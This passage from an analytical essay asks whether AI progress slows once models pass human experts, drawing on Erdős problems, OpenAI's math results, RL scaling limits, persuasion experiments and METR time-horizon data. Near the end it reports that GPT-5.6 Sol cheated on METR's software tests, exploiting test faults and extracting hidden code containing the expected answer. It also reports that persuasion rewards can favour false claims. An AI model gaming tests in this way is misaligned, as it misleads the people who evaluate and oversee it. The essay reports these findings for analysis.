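GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, because 68 attempts at $300 each produced two solutions.

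Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. These raised the total to five problems and brought the bill to over $220,000:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

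Erdős posed Problem 1 in 1931. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in such a set of *n* positive whole numbers. Doubling each time makes the largest number half of 2^*n*, and mathematicians had reduced this to about 22% of 2^*n*. Erdős conjectured that it could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this by proving that the fraction can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough.

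More attempts didn't help on most of the other problems. Astra tried 56 of them two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. If each attempt had had a 10% chance of success, about 17 would have succeeded. Astra seems to have been fairly reliable on a few of the problems and far from solving most of them, at least at these budgets.

The scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because it also had to write its proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Lean has verified that Astra's five proofs are correct, but mathematicians still have to work out how much new thinking they contain. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solving even a famous problem may take only a small change to a known method.

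### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results and cover most areas of mathematics. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63% of the groups, which would be about 6% of the problems attempted.

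Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). On average, each result took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Counting failed attempts raises the price per result to between about $1,100 and $11,000, if failures cost as much as successes. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, was far more expensive, using a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

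About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. One of these concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The new proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had been able to rule out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition, which leaves little room for error, and someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check. But this result did not come from OpenAI's usual procedure, so the three-hour average can't be used to estimate the resources it took. Leech and colleagues see little originality in the proof, which is presented as making two existing methods compatible. It may therefore be an example of how a model can go beyond what humans have done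 by combining what different people know.

The results without Lean proofs are less certain. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that, a day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another 14. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of the 30 had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

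Even a Lean proof may not support the paper it accompanies. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different solutions. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements in the new release match the original problems.

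OpenAI made more claims on 26 October. It published a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, which concerns rotating a needle in a small space, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. A third proof, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, is 1,147 pages long. It remains only a claim until others can read it, and OpenAI has left a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with it.

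### Past the frontier in mathematics

Even with these doubts, the results Lean has checked rule out a plateau at human level in mathematics. Astra twice disproved a conjecture that had been open for 95 years. Progress also seems to have been speeding up. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of his 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release.

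This is weaker evidence against a kink, because nobody has measured progress before and after the frontier on the same scale. A developer that spends more can solve more problems even if each one gets harder. It is also unclear how much of the progress came from RL with verifiable rewards, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained the model behind the manuscripts, and the model still learned first from what people had written.

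The benchmark also tests AI only on questions that people have chosen. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate statements in his own research than to prove them. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of its questions itself, because the questions are so specific or contradict what experts believed, but OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. Lean can check the answers to such questions, but not whether the questions were worth asking.

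## Learning from experience where checking is hard

No program can check a legal strategy or a company reorganisation the way Lean checks a proof. A firm that reorganises its sales team may find out a year later whether sales rose, and even then it can't be sure why. Ord told 80,000 Hours that RL could take game-playing programs beyond human ability because there was an objective way to rate good play. If RL needs such a rating, progress in law, management and much of science could still slow near the level of the best human work.

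### Rewards from measured outcomes

Silver and Sutton, who accept much of the slowdown argument, make the strongest case that RL will reach this kind of work. They think that imitating people probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, and that progress from human data alone is already slowing. They expect AI agents to get past this limit by generating their own data, which improves as the agents do.

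Developers often ask an expert to judge a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits the model, because it can't learn a strategy whose merits the expert fails to see. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what happened when someone acted on the answer. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who ate the cake, rather than from an expert who only read the recipe. Work that can't be checked automatically can still supply rewards, since companies already record profits and error rates, and schools record exam results.

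A single measurement is usually a poor goal, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a second neural network could combine several into a goal that suits the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, then change the combination if the user is unhappy with the results. The system would then learn mostly from measurements, guided by a little human feedback.

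They also want agents to keep learning after release. Most chatbots carry little over from one conversation to the next. A health assistant with a continuous stream of experience could give advice in spring and see in autumn whether the person was sleeping better.

Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation. But their evidence comes mostly from games and mathematics, and their health and business agents are hypothetical. They concede that earlier RL agents never moved from simulators to open-ended problems. According to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), Sutton repeated the argument in his first large public talk after receiving the Turing Award.

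Real outcomes are also noisy. Suppose an agent finds a way of running a shop that raises sales by 1%, while weekly sales vary by about 10% for other reasons. Telling the improvement from chance, by the usual statistical standard, would take about 800 weeks of sales with the new method and 800 without it. One shop would need 31 years to collect that much data, but a chain of 100 shops would need only 16 weeks. An agent could therefore learn things about shops that no single shopkeeper could. It would struggle more to learn which mergers a chief executive should approve, because few companies make many mergers.

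### How little a pass or fail tells

Even a clear outcome may carry little information. Ord estimates in the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a model gains at most about three bits per token for most of pretraining. By contrast, a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit for a whole attempt, however long, and far less when success is rare.

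The table compares these figures, using Ord's rough estimates of how many tokens a model generates in each attempt.

| Type of training | Chance of success | Tokens per signal | Bits per signal | Tokens needed to match one pretraining token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | – | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard reasoning problem | 50% | 10,000 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Hard reasoning problem | 1% | 10,000 | 0.08 | About 370,000 |
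| Long software task | 50% | 1 million | 1 | 3 million |
| Long software task | 1% | 1 million | 0.08 | About 37 million |

The long task would take a person about an hour and a half. A model that learned to manage month-long projects from pass-or-fail rewards would get at most one bit of information from each.

Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. A model nearly always benefits from learning whether an attempt succeeded, but seldom from learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Developers can also give partial credit. A mark out of 100 could carry more than six bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

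His calculation also covers only the reward. A lawyer who loses a case can read the judge's reasons, which may run to thousands of words. A model could learn to predict those reasons word by word, as it learns to predict other text in pretraining. An agent that learns from everything it observes, as Silver and Sutton propose, would face a much looser limit than one that learns only whether it won.

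Ord suspects that the main drawback of RL will be a loss of breadth. RL has taken programs past human level at single games without any abrupt change in the rate of progress, but DeepMind found that training a program on one Atari video game usually made it harder for the program to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, gave models many skills that their developers hadn't aimed for. If Ord is right, models that become superhuman at mathematics won't also become superhuman at legal judgement as a result, and developers will have to train models separately on each kind of work.

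### The returns to more training

A reasoning model can improve through more RL during training or through more thinking about each question. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking typically takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. Developers could make the first big increases because they had started with so little RL, but he expected further increases of that size to become impractical soon.

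Ord concluded that most future gains from RL would depend on longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model. In the discussion of *How well does RL scale?* (2025), the LessWrong version of his essay, he noted that many people pay about $1 a day for AI. If a model needed 1,000 times as much thinking, they would have to pay about $1,000 a day.

One commenter replied that RL also raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both have plenty of thinking time. Models that can complete longer tasks are also more valuable, so customers may pay more for them. Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking useful but doubted that many customers outside fields such as programming would pay 100 times as much.

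Another commenter pointed out, and Ord accepted, that low information per token can't by itself explain diminishing returns. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, each further tenfold increase in compute would still help as much as the last.

The two of them found a partial explanation in the growing length of the attempts. During DeepSeek's training of R1, attempts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. Developers could reduce this problem by controlling the length. The commenter guessed that matching a tenfold increase in pretraining would take a 30- to 100-fold increase in RL, compared with the 1,000-fold increase that Ord's figures imply.

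Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Ord's estimate also dates from October 2025. OpenAI's mathematical results a year later show that models kept improving, but outsiders don't know how much RL those results required. Ord's estimate is probably too optimistic for law or management, since it comes from tasks that a computer can mark almost for free.

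### Persuasion

Persuasion has no answer key, but researchers can measure whether someone changes their mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. They were not told which they were talking to.

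The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
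| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI systems were six general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers prompted them to persuade by providing information, and they describe no special training in persuasion. So the result doesn't show that AI surpassed the experts by learning from the outcomes of its own conversations.

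Much of the AI systems' lead came from speed and volume. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. This fits the idea that models trained largely on human work end up close to the best people in skill. It also shows that a system can beat those people without being more skilful, by doing more in the same time.

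In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7. But the effect on opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. The experiments involved only text conversations between strangers, so the results may not apply to a salesperson who has known a client for years.

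### Open research questions

A computer can score some AI research work, but not all of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the training speed of a small language model. They wanted to know whether agents could also answer a research question with no score to improve.

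Researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and more money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in their computing systems, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. They also proposed ideas similar to the original authors'. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their model budgets, even though their papers still fell short of their own standards.

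Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, on more papers. Still, researchers seldom write down how they decide when an idea deserves another week of work, so models plausibly learn less of this skill from published work.

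### Graders that stand in for outcomes

Developers could train this kind of judgement if they had a cheap substitute for an expert's verdict. One option is a rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to mark each attempt. A rubric gives partial credit, so it can carry more information than a pass or fail. But a model trained this way may learn to meet the criteria without doing better work, and the rubric can only include criteria its writers thought of.

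The agents' own reviewers give some reason for hope. Kirgis and colleagues had each agent send its drafts to a second copy of the model acting as referee. The referee never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. If AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, RL with an AI referee could lead to rapid progress. However, both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

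Human verdicts are an unreliable standard too. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A grader trained on such decisions would learn from labels that depend heavily on chance.

A grader can also learn from measured outcomes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much each turn would change a person's belief. The study also trained models to copy 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, and found that such training could substantially increase persuasiveness. So a model can learn from outcomes in a field that has no automatic check, at least when each outcome arrives within minutes and researchers can pay for tens of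 thousands of trials.

The reward can still encourage the wrong behaviour. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and that people were largely unable to tell when their partner had made false claims. Rewarding a model for changing minds would therefore do little to make it accurate. Similarly, in an interview with the podcast host Wiblin (2026), Ord says he thinks today's models produce answers that users find convincing, and that their mistakes may be getting harder to detect rather than rarer.

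### Simulators and faster learning

An agent could also practise in a learned simulator, a model that predicts the results of its actions. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant that predicts how a gym or a podcast would affect someone's sleep before it recommends either. They cite a program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned. An agent with a simulator of a company could practise running it for a simulated year in minutes.

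The rules of Go never change, but a simulator of a company has to learn from what companies have done before. It will be least reliable about strategies that nobody has tried, which are the ones an agent beyond the human frontier most needs to test. An agent that searches for the highest predicted profit may also choose a strategy that looks good only because of the simulator's errors. Silver and Sutton would keep correcting the simulator with real results. A simulator corrected this way could greatly reduce the number of real trials, but some would still be necessary.

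A model that learned more from each trial would also need fewer trials, and people seem to need far fewer examples than language models do. One approach might be to let the model consult a record of its experience while it works, instead of storing everything in its weights. A commenter on *How well does RL scale?* calculated that three years of experience at 40,000 tokens a day would come to 44 million. Models at the time could accept about one million tokens, and the commenter thought they would need further RL to use even that many well.

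### Experience that takes years

None of these remedies removes the need to wait for events that haven't happened yet. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord imagines a superintelligence that has learned everything it could inside a data centre. He compares it to a brilliant new graduate who would be the best candidate for an entry-level job in any field. It still might not be ready to run Apple, because it wouldn't know the company's culture, have earned anyone's trust or have made decisions through a full business cycle. Ord guesses that reaching senior level could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

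Copies of the system could share what they learn. If 1,000 copies each managed a company for a month, they would gather 83 years of experience between them. But none would have data on how its decisions turned out a year later. Records of people's decisions would help, though Ord expects AI to create unprecedented conditions.

Human managers would face the same new conditions, and some of their experience would go out of date, so a 20-year wait would protect them less than it might seem. The wait matters more for how fast AI can improve once it has overtaken them. Silver and Sutton describe slow real-world trials, such as those for new drugs, as a possible "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. If a result takes a year to appear, an agent can run thousands of trials at once, but it must wait a year before using the results to design the next ones.

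## The shape of capability curves near expert level

If the argument for a slowdown is right, charts of AI ability over time should bend more sharply for work that is slow or hard to check than for work that a computer can check. We can test this in some ways with results up to late 2026, although many of the scales researchers use can create or hide a bend.

### Four possible curves

Suppose the human frontier is at 100 points on some scale, and an AI system at 50 points gains 10 points a year. The table shows how much the system would gain each year at higher levels on four curves.

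| Curve | Yearly gain at 50 | At 75 | At 90 | At 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 10 | 10 | 10 | Never gets there |
| Kink | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Gradual slowdown | 10 | 7 | 5.2 | 4 |
| No change | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The argument's strong conclusion is that no method works above the frontier, which gives a plateau. Its weak conclusion gives a kink. In that case, all four premises hold, and copying works at full speed until the system reaches the frontier. After that, other methods add only four points a year.

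All four premises also hold in the gradual slowdown, but copying yields less as the gap closes, as in the formula for countries' growth. Here copying adds 12% of the remaining gap each year, and other methods again add four points. If progress doesn't change at all, at least one premise is false, though possibly only the fourth.

The kink and the gradual slowdown both have a slowdown factor of 2.5 if measurement starts at 50 points. If it starts at 90, the factor is still 2.5 for the kink but only 1.3 for the gradual slowdown. Anyone who compares only the years just before and after AI passes the best humans could therefore miss most of a gradual slowdown.

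The argument implies different curves for different tasks, because its third premise, that other methods are slower than copying, is weakest where a computer can check the answer. In mathematics and programming, RL can keep improving a model when there is nothing left to copy, so the curve should bend only slightly or not at all. In law or management, it should bend sharply or flatten.

However, RL with verifiable rewards also speeds up progress on checkable work well below expert level, so a gap between checkable and uncheckable work would appear even if the human frontier made no difference. The argument therefore needs evidence that progress on uncheckable work slows as models get close to the level of the best people.

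### How a scale can bend the curve

Suppose a model's odds of answering a typical test question correctly quadruple every year. The *log-odds*, which are the natural logarithm of those odds, then rise by the same amount each year, but the yearly gain in the percentage of correct answers varies.

| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain in score | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
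| 0 | 1 to 16 | 5.9% | – | −2.8 | – |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 14.1 points | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 30 points | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 30 points | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 14.1 points | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 4.3 points | 4.2 | 1.4 |

If experts score 80% on this test, the model gains 30 points in the year it catches up with them and only 4.3 points two years later. Its log-odds rise steadily throughout, even though progress measured in points appears to slow by a factor of seven just above expert level.

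Scores near zero mislead in the opposite direction. Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that benchmark scores do not rise in a straight line over time. For tasks that AI can barely do, a straight-line forecast could put success decades or even centuries away.

Log-odds are not always the right scale either, and they can't correct for mistakes in the answer key. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%, and its measured log-odds can't rise above about 2.9. As a model improves, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of its apparent errors. Such mistakes can be common even in carefully made tests. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

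The choice of problems also affects the shape of the curve. Test-makers usually need to know the answers, so they choose problems that someone has solved. A perfect score then shows that a model can match the best existing answers, and a better model can't score any higher. Tests of open problems have the opposite bias, because they leave out every problem that people found easy enough to solve.

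If each unit on a scale takes less real improvement than the one before, a model whose progress is slowing can still gain the same number of units every year.

### Two tests with a maximum score

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by experts in more than 100 fields. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that the best models' scores on it had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of that year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best score rose from about 75% to 85% over a similar period.

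The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was twice as large as the gain on GPQA in percentage points and about three times as large in log-odds (1.8 against 0.6). So the percentage scale doesn't explain why progress on GPQA was slower. GPQA's remaining questions may be unusually hard for models, or some of its official answers may be wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam can show that a model knows more than any one expert, since nobody is an expert in 100 fields. But the best specialists in each field wrote the questions and answers, so the exam can't show that the model is better than they are in their own fields.

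FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test, went from launch to saturation in 14 months. The best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5% of 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the corrected, 43-problem version. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

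Scores rose extremely fast up to the top of the test, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown that starts well below expert level in mathematics. But the test can't measure progress beyond that point. Each of the 43 problems is worth 2.3 percentage points, so a model that can solve 98% of such problems will often get the same score as one that can solve 99.9%. The problems also had known answers, so even a perfect score would not show that a model had surpassed the best human work.

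Astra solved two of the 68 open Erdős problems, or about 3%, when it had one attempt at each, compared with 98% on the Tier 4 problems. The human frontier may not be the only cause of this drop, because the Erdős problems were probably also harder. Everyone who had tried them had failed, while somebody could solve the Tier 4 problems. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how fast models are improving on either side of the frontier.

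### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index by assuming that a model's score on each test follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. It estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so results on a new, harder test can extend the scale once models score near the maximum on an old one.

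GPT-4 has an index score of about 126, GPT-5 has 150 and GPT-6 Astra has 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, and this is in line with both estimates.

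The index therefore shows that progress sped up in 2024 and then continued at a roughly steady rate, during years when models passed many experts on many tests. If most of these tests had a sharp kink at expert level, it should have shown up in the index by now.

The index includes no human experts, so it doesn't show when models reached expert level. Its units also depend on the assumed S-curve and on which tests Epoch AI includes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the index isn't tied to any outside measure, which lets it combine many tests but makes it harder to interpret.

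The change in tests could also explain some of the speed-up in 2024. Developers began releasing reasoning models that year, and newer tests tend to focus on the maths, coding and long reasoning that those models were trained for. An index with more of these tests will rise faster even if models are improving no faster at other work.

The index has no maximum score, so in principle it can show performance above expert level, but only if it includes tests that go beyond what experts can do. Otherwise it can't measure further progress once models score almost perfectly on the hardest test.

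### Anthropic's faster year

Newer data from Anthropic suggest that its models have started improving even faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

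METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, it is evidence against the fourth premise, that nothing speeds up enough to compensate. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. But before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check this. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

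Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data include three internal models better than any the public has seen. These models strongly affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If Naam is right, part of the doubling reflects Anthropic's catch-up rate. This would also help explain why Epoch AI's index, which follows the best model from any company, shows no similar doubling.

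### METR's time horizons

METR is best known for its *time horizons*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to task length. A model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to finish a task of that length.

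*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1 and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6.

The most recent figures are the least certain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours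 or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

Cheating made the measurements even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such attempts. METR doesn't consider any figure in that range a reliable measure of what the model can do.

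Equal increases in time horizon also don't represent equal improvements in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 was in the easy range, so AI has probably improved more since o1 than the chart shows.

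Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that length may relate to difficulty differently for tasks longer than a day. A bend in the curve in that range could therefore come from the tasks instead of the models.

A time horizon also can't easily measure performance above expert level, because METR needs to know how long each task takes a person, and there is no such time for a task nobody can complete. METR uses expert estimates when it lacks reliable timings, as it did for 29% of the tasks, but an estimate for an unsolved problem would be little more than a guess. A horizon of a month would show that a model can do work that takes a person a month, but not that it can do anything people can't.

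The curves may also bend in future for reasons unrelated to expert level. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Like Ord, it predicts that the quick gains from scaling up RL will end. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when RL makes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

### The sigmoid dispute

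*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that a coming plateau fits METR's data at least as well as continued exponential growth does. It also appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that at first looks exponential and later levels off:

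horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^−(a × date + b))

They used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and chose the ceiling, *a* and *b* to minimise the squared errors. The resulting curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, is on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

A sigmoid reaches half of its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, and METR estimated its horizon at the time as 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes close to GPT-5, the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

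The comparison of errors favours the sigmoid because the two curves were fitted differently. A 20% error is less than a minute for a model with a 4-minute horizon, but 24 minutes for one with a 2-hour horizon. The sigmoid was fitted using squared errors, so the second error counted 900 times as much and the fit depended mostly on the newest models. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, where the two errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them.

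METR gives a more general reason to distrust such fits, in an explanation of its own method that doesn't mention this paper. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR also says it has seen no evidence of growth slowing.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which multiplies a base model's ability by a boost from reasoning. Each factor follows its own sigmoid, with an inflection point in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. They prove that the product of several sigmoids with staggered inflection points can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. On this view, past growth looked steady because new techniques arrived in time to replace old ones, and growth will end if no more arrive.

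Later results count heavily against the single sigmoid. The estimated horizons of Opus 4.6 (12 hours) and Mythos Preview (16 hours or more) are both well above its ceiling. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon to about 3 hours. On the new tasks the ceiling would be about 6 hours, which is within the wide interval for Opus 4.6 but far below the estimate for Mythos Preview.

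These models can't test the second model, because its forecasts stay close to METR's trend until about July 2026. There is less evidence from after that date. GPT-6 Astra's index score in September was on trend, and METR's November update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Neither result fits well with a plateau in mid-2026, but a few months of data can't rule out a gradual slowdown.

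Even if a sigmoid fit the data well, it would give little support to the argument about copying. Ge and colleagues expect progress to level off when a technique is exhausted, whether or not models have reached the best human work. A ceiling of a few hours of software work would be far below the best human work.

### Work that needs judgement

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR can score all of its original tasks automatically, which limits how open-ended they can be. METR itself has found that AI agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole.

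The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results fit the prediction that AI will do better on checkable tasks, but they cover only one point in time. To look for a kink, METR would have to run the same tasks on several generations of models.

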